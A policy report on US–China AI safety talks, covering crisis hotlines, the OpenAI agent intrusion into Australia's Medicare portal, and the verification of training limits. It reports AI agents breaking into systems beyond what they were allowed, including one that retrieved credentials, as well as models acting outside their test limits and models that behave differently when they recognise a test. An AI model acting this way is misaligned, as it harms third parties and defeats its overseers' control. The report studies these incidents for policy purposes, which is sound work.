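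OpenAI found the intrusion only because its models broke into Hugging Face in July, which led it to review billions of earlier runs. The dates come from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the intrusion to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 |
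| From that record to OpenAI's first email | 12 August or earlier to 10 September | At least 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 September to about 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 a.m. to a public address for reporting security problems. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw it almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. They began testing the claim after the weekend and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. A dedicated line with someone on duty could have saved most of the last nine days. It would not have shortened the 83 days before them, when the Australians did not know and OpenAI either did not know or had not told them.

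The first email was also wrong about credentials (passwords or access keys). OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed them, but its public statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An ally may accept such a correction as an honest mistake, but a rival could easily take it as proof that the first message was a lie. The sender of a warning should therefore distinguish "we have found no evidence so far" from "it did not happen", and promise updates from the start.

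Outsiders also disagreed about what had happened. Martin reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (2026) that security researchers doubted the agent had needed to hack anything, because the portal's archived code sent visitors to a page that required no login. At that point, neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had released the agent's activity logs. OpenAI later said that the model had run commands and retrieved credentials, which makes the researchers' explanation less likely. Giving both sides the same records, which is one purpose of the follow-up step, would have shortened the dispute.

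Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable" and complained about the delay of nearly three months, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). His government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help create ways for developers and governments to disclose such incidents. Australia is a close American ally and had no reason to suspect an act of war, whereas China would have had much more reason to suspect one.

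### What earlier hotlines achieved

The best-known precedent is the line between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis a year earlier, Soviet diplomats in Washington had relied on a telegraph company's runner to collect their urgent messages, according to a 2024 article proposing an AI hotline in Lawfare, an American site on national security law. The new link carried typed text, which gave both sides time to translate and think. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* during the Six-Day War, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were going to help it. An AI warning would likewise explain an alarming movement before the other side draws its own conclusion.

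The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with smaller dangers. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. The two navies agreed not to stage mock attacks, to signal their intentions and to meet every year to review what had gone wrong. Dangerous encounters became less common, and the navies kept up the reviews even when relations were tense in the early 1980s. AI incidents could be harder to review than near-collisions, which both crews can see, because a company may be the only one that knows why its AI agent entered a foreign server.

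In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up nuclear risk reduction centres, offices that exchange notices of missile launches and other military information in fixed formats. Staff are on duty around the clock, and the routine notices keep the link in working order. In 2013 the two countries began using the link for cyber incidents too. In 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. The message arrived, but Russia continued to deny any involvement.

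Crisis hotlines with China have a worse record. Karson and Koh report that China did not answer American calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island in 2001. A separate defence line requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. China left it unused when Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022 and when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023.

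These failures had political rather than technical causes. In 2022 China cancelled several related military talks in retaliation for Pelosi's visit, though it did not formally suspend the defence line. Obama and Xi agreed on a cybercrime hotline in 2015, but there is little public record of its use in a crisis. China may be more willing to answer if its own systems are at risk, but counting on that would be unwise.

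### Which incidents should count?

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche cited Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication. According to EconoTimes, he argued that Washington and Beijing have not agreed on which incidents call for a warning or how the side receiving one should respond. Either side could therefore mistake a technical event for an attack.

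Karson and Koh would define an incident as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly or falls into the wrong hands, and thereby endangers life or property enough to require an urgent, large-scale response. This usefully excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse. But it would probably also exclude the Australian case, since nobody's life was in danger and the damage was small. Because the threshold is based only on harm, it might also exclude the intrusion at the Chinese power company, which could start a serious crisis because of how it looks.

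Public health has a broader test. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a government must notify the organization within 24 hours of assessing an outbreak if it meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. For AI, the criteria could be that the damage is serious, the behaviour was unexpected, it crossed a border, or the other country could take it for an attack. The Australian case would meet the second and third.

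Many trivial incidents would also qualify. OpenAI told Martin that its review also covered lower-severity activity, such as agents spamming websites, and would take months. If every such case produced an urgent alert, the officials on duty would soon stop paying attention. The governments could reserve immediate alerts for serious damage and anything that resembles an attack, and share the rest in a regular list. Karson and Koh also want different tiers of use, with routine exchanges to keep the channel working between emergencies.

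They would leave attribution and clearly hostile state operations to other channels. That makes sense for a known attack, but the victim of a break-in often does not know who is responsible. In the hypothetical case, China discovers the intrusion before the American company does. The channel would have to let Chinese officials ask whether an American test was responsible without first accusing anyone. Washington would then need a way to question its AI companies quickly.

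Military incidents are more contentious. Karson and Koh prefer a civilian channel because China tends to cut military contacts first. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, another IAPS proposal, would include military specialists and adapt the existing defence lines for military AI. An incident in spring 2026 supports their view. According to TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China*, an intelligence error nearly led American forces to board a Chinese merchant ship in the Middle East. A civilian office would have had trouble explaining a boarding already under way. Separate civilian and military lines with shared definitions would keep the whole arrangement from depending on the armed forces.

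### Who would answer, and how fast?

Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end, with technical help from CAISI, which already works with the leading American developers. The department also hosts the American nuclear risk reduction centre. For the Chinese end, they propose that the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration run it together, or that the Cyberspace Administration take the lead so that warnings reach technical experts immediately. Bessent and He Lifeng, who led the September talks, hold economic posts. Their political influence could help to set up the channel, but neither the Treasury nor the trade negotiators seem suited to assessing technical evidence at any hour.

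The defence line's 48 hours' notice is clearly too slow. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* describes expert proposals that include a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, and its title suggests that some experts are thinking in terms of minutes. No company can explain an intrusion properly that quickly, so a short alert could go out first, with the affected systems, the times and a promise of more detail. The fuller account could follow within a day or so.

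The receiver's first duty could be only to have an on-call officer confirm receipt within a fixed time. Both governments would agree beforehand that a confirmation implied neither goodwill nor acceptance of the explanation. That might make it easier for Beijing to answer during a dispute. The receiver could also agree to check its own records and ask questions before retaliating, though neither government is likely to promise to wait if it believes an attack is still going on.

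Godek and Elmgren propose supporting the channel with a standing dialogue to develop shared definitions, exchange routine information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Their model is the US–China military maritime talks that began in 1998. The model is fair but not especially robust, because China cancelled those talks after Pelosi's visit and resumed them only in 2024. Karson and Koh point to existing templates for the content of messages, including a reporting framework from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The two governments could test such a template on an invented case like the break-in at the power company and time each step.

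## What are the arguments for and against the talks?

Most of the American analysts who have written about the talks, including most of the sceptics, accept that officials should meet. They disagree about which subjects to discuss, whether Washington should tighten chip controls at the same time, and whether either side should make promises that the other cannot check.

Supporters don't expect much from the talks either. At a Brookings Institution discussion on 6 October 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hoped for something short of cooperation but better than unrestrained competition, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The scholars at Fudan University also thought the May summit mattered for AI because it could lead to a lasting dialogue, not because of any immediate breakthrough.

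### What could Washington learn about Chinese AI?

Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, gave a reason for holding talks that applies even if they produce no agreement. According to Chow, she said at an Asia Society event in July 2026 that dialogue shows Americans where China is going with AI, including its successes and failures. She added that without dialogue, Washington would find it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them.

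Chinese officials can also learn about American weaknesses from the talks, and they will say less if they think the Americans are there to look for Chinese ones. How much the Americans learn depends partly on who attends, and so far diplomats and trade officials have led the Chinese side. Americans can already learn a lot about Chinese models by downloading them, so talks are more useful for finding out who makes decisions in Beijing and what worries those officials.

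The public cannot check Chu's claim because officials would keep what they learned secret. To check it, the officials could write down what they believe about Chinese safety testing before a meeting and see afterwards how much of it they had to change.

### Could talks keep an accident from becoming a crisis?

AI systems from both countries got out of control in the summer of 2026. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic found that its own models had compromised three other organisations. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 also acted outside the limits of their safety tests. Such an accident could look like an attack if it crossed from one country to the other.

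*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argued that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis comes. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thought that intense competition made diplomacy more necessary, and wrote that nothing could replace direct contact between governments, even if it was modest at first.

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, supports the talks but doubts that a communication channel will work just because it exists. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, he notes that China left the defence line unanswered in 2023 and warns that a political crisis could make an AI hotline useless too. Godek and Elmgren are more hopeful. They found that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if it meets regularly, has a narrow scope and is useful to both sides.

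Incidents like those of 2026 are a good reason to build a channel, but the record of earlier hotlines suggests that neither government should rely on it alone. Unannounced test calls would show whether anyone answers on an ordinary day, but not whether leaders would let their officials answer during a dispute over Taiwan.

### Which safety methods could rivals share?

Some safety research would help a rival avoid accidents without helping it much to build stronger models or weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Siddiqui and McGurk, 2025) examines three dangers of cooperation: advancing dangerous capabilities, exposing sensitive information, and giving the other side opportunities to do harm. It finds that shared protocols and methods for verifying what others do with AI might be suitable areas for cooperation.

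At Brookings, Sheehan gave more specific examples of what the two countries could discuss: how to test for loss of control, how to build closed test environments that a model can't escape, and how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Such a model could pass every test and then misbehave in use. A method for detecting this would help testers in both countries and would reveal little about how to make a model more capable.

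But sharing can be risky, because methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful to an army. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", starting with limited information about incidents, some of it already public. This would reveal very few secrets but also teach the other side less.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, would go further. Its paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed that both countries publish their latest research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and on controlling models. It suggested that some American research might be worth publishing even if China published nothing in return, because Chinese developers could use it to make their models safer. That is a reasonable argument for publishing methods that prevent accidents, since Americans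 also use Chinese models, but a weaker one for publishing methods that would improve a weapon.

Neither country has been very open so far. A column in the Jewish World Review, citing the consultancy Concordia AI, reported that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year. The US government has kept its framework for reviewing new American models secret, according to the Center for American Progress.

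### Would China use the talks to seek chips?

Chris McGuire, who led work on US–China AI policy at Biden's National Security Council, expects China to use safety talks to try to loosen US export controls, as he thinks it did in Geneva. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argued that Beijing worries more about falling behind the United States than about criminals with powerful models, and that export controls are the biggest obstacle to catching up. He added that leading Chinese military strategists see arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages.

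McGuire would still hold talks, but only on safety and combined with "maximum pressure" on chips. He estimated that China would produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American companies in 2026, and that much tighter controls could extend the American lead from 8 months to 18 or 24. He argued that China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on both sides, and would be more likely to keep its promises. Anthropic also supports tighter controls, Domino Theory reported. The company argued that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release products faster and spend less time on safety. Anthropic would also benefit from weaker Chinese competitors.

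Paul Triolo replied that publicly blaming China's progress on loopholes and theft would make technical talks harder. Unlike McGuire, Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thought Washington should consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact, since the controls had not stopped China from building powerful AI. Singer rejected any such trade but wanted narrow talks on extreme risks.

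The weakest step in McGuire's argument is the claim that a larger gap would make China more willing to accept limits. China is behind in nuclear weapons, and that has not made it willing to negotiate about them. Kimmel thinks China is racing for nuclear parity because it does not want to bargain from behind, and he considers this the closer parallel to AI. McGuire answers that China has never been through anything like the Cuban missile crisis, which pushed Washington and Moscow into their first agreements. But that suggests fear of a catastrophe matters more than the size of the gap.

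The September discussion of the incident channel did not cover chip controls, so as far as is publicly known, China did not make chips a condition at that stage. Trump and Xi also met in Shenzhen that autumn, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. US pressure on chips therefore did not end contact, but it has not produced any known Chinese concession either.

Chen Xia, the sceptical columnist from Shandong, told readers that Trump's overture was a tactic for the midterm elections and predicted that Washington's policy of containing China would become more obvious after the vote, Asia Times reported. The new chip rule, which came about two weeks after the elections, fits that prediction. But Trump also kept talking to Xi about AI, which Chen's explanation does not account for.

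### Could talks become a substitute for action?

Andrew Harding of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wanted Washington to judge summits by whether China carried out its promises. In *Xi Comes to Washington* (2026), he cited reports that the May aircraft deal was "falling apart" by July and that China had been slow to buy soybeans. He doubted that guardrails would restrain China unless the United States could verify and enforce them.

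Both governments may have reasons to hold talks even if the talks achieve nothing. Kimmel, summarising the views of hawks, wrote that talks can give an otherwise difficult summit a result, make a government look responsible or delay binding rules. Vaguely worded promises can also achieve little. In 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would support hacking to steal trade secrets "with the intent" of helping its companies commercially. Neither side trusted the other to judge intent, and Kimmel described the agreement as short-lived and unenforceable.

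The same problem could affect newer wording. When Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, he may mean AI that is safe for its users, or Chinese technology that foreigners cannot interfere with. On the US side, Bessent's phrase "best practices" is no clearer.

Kimmel thinks the two governments should choose their topics carefully. He asked 13 experts to rate 12 possible topics from 1 to 5 for importance and for the chance that government talks would make progress on them. Seven of the experts were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six worked on AI safety or took part in unofficial talks.

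Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials were much less hopeful. They thought progress was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new AI models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. When Kimmel combined importance and feasibility, the leading topics also included AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction, controls on models' biological abilities, and non-state actors. The survey is small, and Kimmel found most of the participants through his own contacts, so it is better evidence of what experienced negotiators worry about than of how likely success is.

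The AI talks have so far shown little sign of stopping either government from acting alone. The US introduced new chip restrictions while they were under way, and China published its guidelines for AI agents in the month of the summit.

### Do the talks leave out the race itself?

Some critics think the agenda is too modest. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling on the US government to support international efforts to "pace the frontier", or slow the automated development of AI so that safety work can keep up. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter.

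The Center for American Progress wanted the American delegation to ask China directly in September whether it would consider such a slowdown. The two sides would first define a "genuine security threat", a phrase from a commentary by the Chinese broadcaster CCTV, which wanted to separate such threats from mere technological competition. CCTV also demanded that any rules apply equally to American companies. The Center replied that Washington already restricted American models more than Chinese ones, because its review framework exempted Chinese open models.

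On 8 September, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If that is his only objection, he should want to know whether China would agree to a joint slowdown, and he would lose little by asking. But Trump wrote that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is a reason to keep going even if China offered to slow down.

James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, also doubted that the time was right for limits. When asked at the Brookings event whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI, he said, "The short answer is no." He said the two countries saw the risks differently and lacked the data needed for such negotiations, and he suggested standards, principles and guidelines instead. Before the May summit, analysts told Semafor that Beijing was unlikely to accept significant guardrails (*AI tensions loom over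 Trump-Xi meeting*).

The governments took up the less controversial parts of the think tank's proposal: an incident channel and a regular dialogue. They have not published a definition of a security threat, a promise to share alignment research or any plan to discuss slowing AI development.

### What about countries outside the talks?

Chen accused Washington of using the talks to push through global rules that would permanently disadvantage other countries. He said China only wanted a fairer voice, but the concern applies to China too. If the two governments wrote a safety standard together, they could choose tests that their own companies would pass easily and that smaller competitors elsewhere could not afford.

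Other countries face the same accidents. OpenAI's model broke into an Australian government service, and a US–China channel would not have warned Australia. Singer answered that global measures need the two leading AI powers to lay the foundation. That argument is persuasive for sharing information, which other countries could join later, but they have a stronger claim to take part from the start in setting rules on what companies may build or sell.

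However, wider talks may be slow. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the two countries as moving further apart at that year's international AI meetings. The Center for American Progress proposed, as a compromise, that Washington consult its allies before seriously considering any joint testing with China.

### Which promises could each side check?

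R Street, an American free-market think tank, supports the talks but opposes any formal limits on AI. Its *AI Dialogue with China* gives two historical warnings. In 1922 five naval powers agreed to limit their battleships. Japan withdrew in 1934 and built as it liked, after the others had spent years planning their navies around the limits. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. The Soviet case is the more serious warning for AI because the violation was secret, while the other naval powers could see Japan leave.

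How easily a government could cheat in secret depends on what it has promised. The table starts with the promises that are easiest to check.

| Promise | What a breach would be | Could the other side see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange test methods | Officials stay away or bring nothing useful | Yes, but not whether they are holding back their best methods |
| Delay the release of open weights | The weights appear early | Yes, because anyone can download them |
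| Test models before public release | A developer skips the tests or invents results | Often, if foreign testers can use the same model |
| Report serious incidents | No warning arrives | Only if the victim finds the intrusion and traces it |
| Limit large training runs | A company trains a bigger model than it declared | Partly at known data centres, poorly at hidden ones |
| Keep people in military decisions | A weapon or command system acts alone | Hardly at all |

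The promises at the top are easy to check partly because they require little. Test results are harder to check, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats proving their authenticity as a separate goal.

#### Limits on training

McGuire wrote that any agreement restricting China's AI development would be impossible to verify, and R Street argued that AI has no equivalent of a battleship's tonnage for inspectors to measure. Computing power is the closest equivalent, because AI chips are physical objects, only a few factories can make the best ones, and large numbers of them use a lot of electricity. A treaty could require inspections of any training run that used more than a certain amount of computing power.

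Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into two parts. Inspectors have to confirm that companies use their declared chips as they say, and that nobody is using undeclared ones. The researchers describe six largely independent ways to gather evidence:

- security features inside the chips that record what they do;
- devices that read the data passing between chips;
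- sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use;
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary intelligence work.

The last three need little new technology, but a government might frighten its staff into silence or teach them to lie. The first three could give firmer evidence, though Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to get around them until engineers have done much more work. Inspectors could already visit data centres, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The strictest kind of audit, designed to catch active deception, is not yet feasible.

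Undeclared chips are a harder problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record how a known group of chips is used, but not a way to find hidden ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that a treaty would first fail at finding hidden chips, as dangerous models came to need fewer of them. They cite Epoch AI, which located the data centres that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to individual companies, but could attribute another 1.12 million only to China as a whole.

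Intelligence agencies could probably find more, since Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites. But satellites may miss data centres that use less than 10 megawatts, which is enough to run about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Spreading 100,000 chips evenly over 20 buildings would keep each building below that size, though it would be harder to use all the chips for a single training run.

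McGuire is therefore mostly right about limits on training in 2026, but his claim is too strong as a prediction. The two countries could probably learn to verify a limit on the largest training runs if both accepted inspectors. A limit low enough to cover every dangerous model would be much harder to check, especially if distillation and better methods keep reducing the computing power developers need.

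#### Military promises

Nuclear inspectors can often rely on physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical, though a treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No such measurement can show whether a drone waits for a person's approval before it fires, because a software update could remove that step without changing the drone's appearance.

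The understanding on military decisions that Bessent announced in November therefore depends on trust. McGuire wrote in May that nuclear weapons were probably the only military field in which both countries would give up the advantages of AI. Bessent's announcement seems to contradict him, but the loosest version of the understanding would require neither country to give up much.

A promise that nobody can check may still be useful if both sides want to keep it anyway. No president wants a machine to start a war without his permission, so each side has its own reasons to keep people in charge of that decision. Verification matters more when cheating would bring a large advantage, as it could with a secret training run or a drone that fires too quickly for a human to approve.

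### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Officials in the AI dialogue know whether China asks for chips there, and publishing the agendas would let others find out. The American delegation could ask whether Beijing would consider a joint slowdown, but a yes would prove little unless it could be checked. The two governments could also test the verification tools. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes in which experts try to defeat the proposed methods, and a small data centre with no secrets would be enough for a first test.

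McGuire's main claim is much harder to test. Washington would have to tighten its controls for years and then see whether Beijing became more willing to accept limits. By then it would be too late to try a more conciliatory policy under the same conditions. How much say other countries should have is partly a question of fairness, so evidence cannot settle that either.
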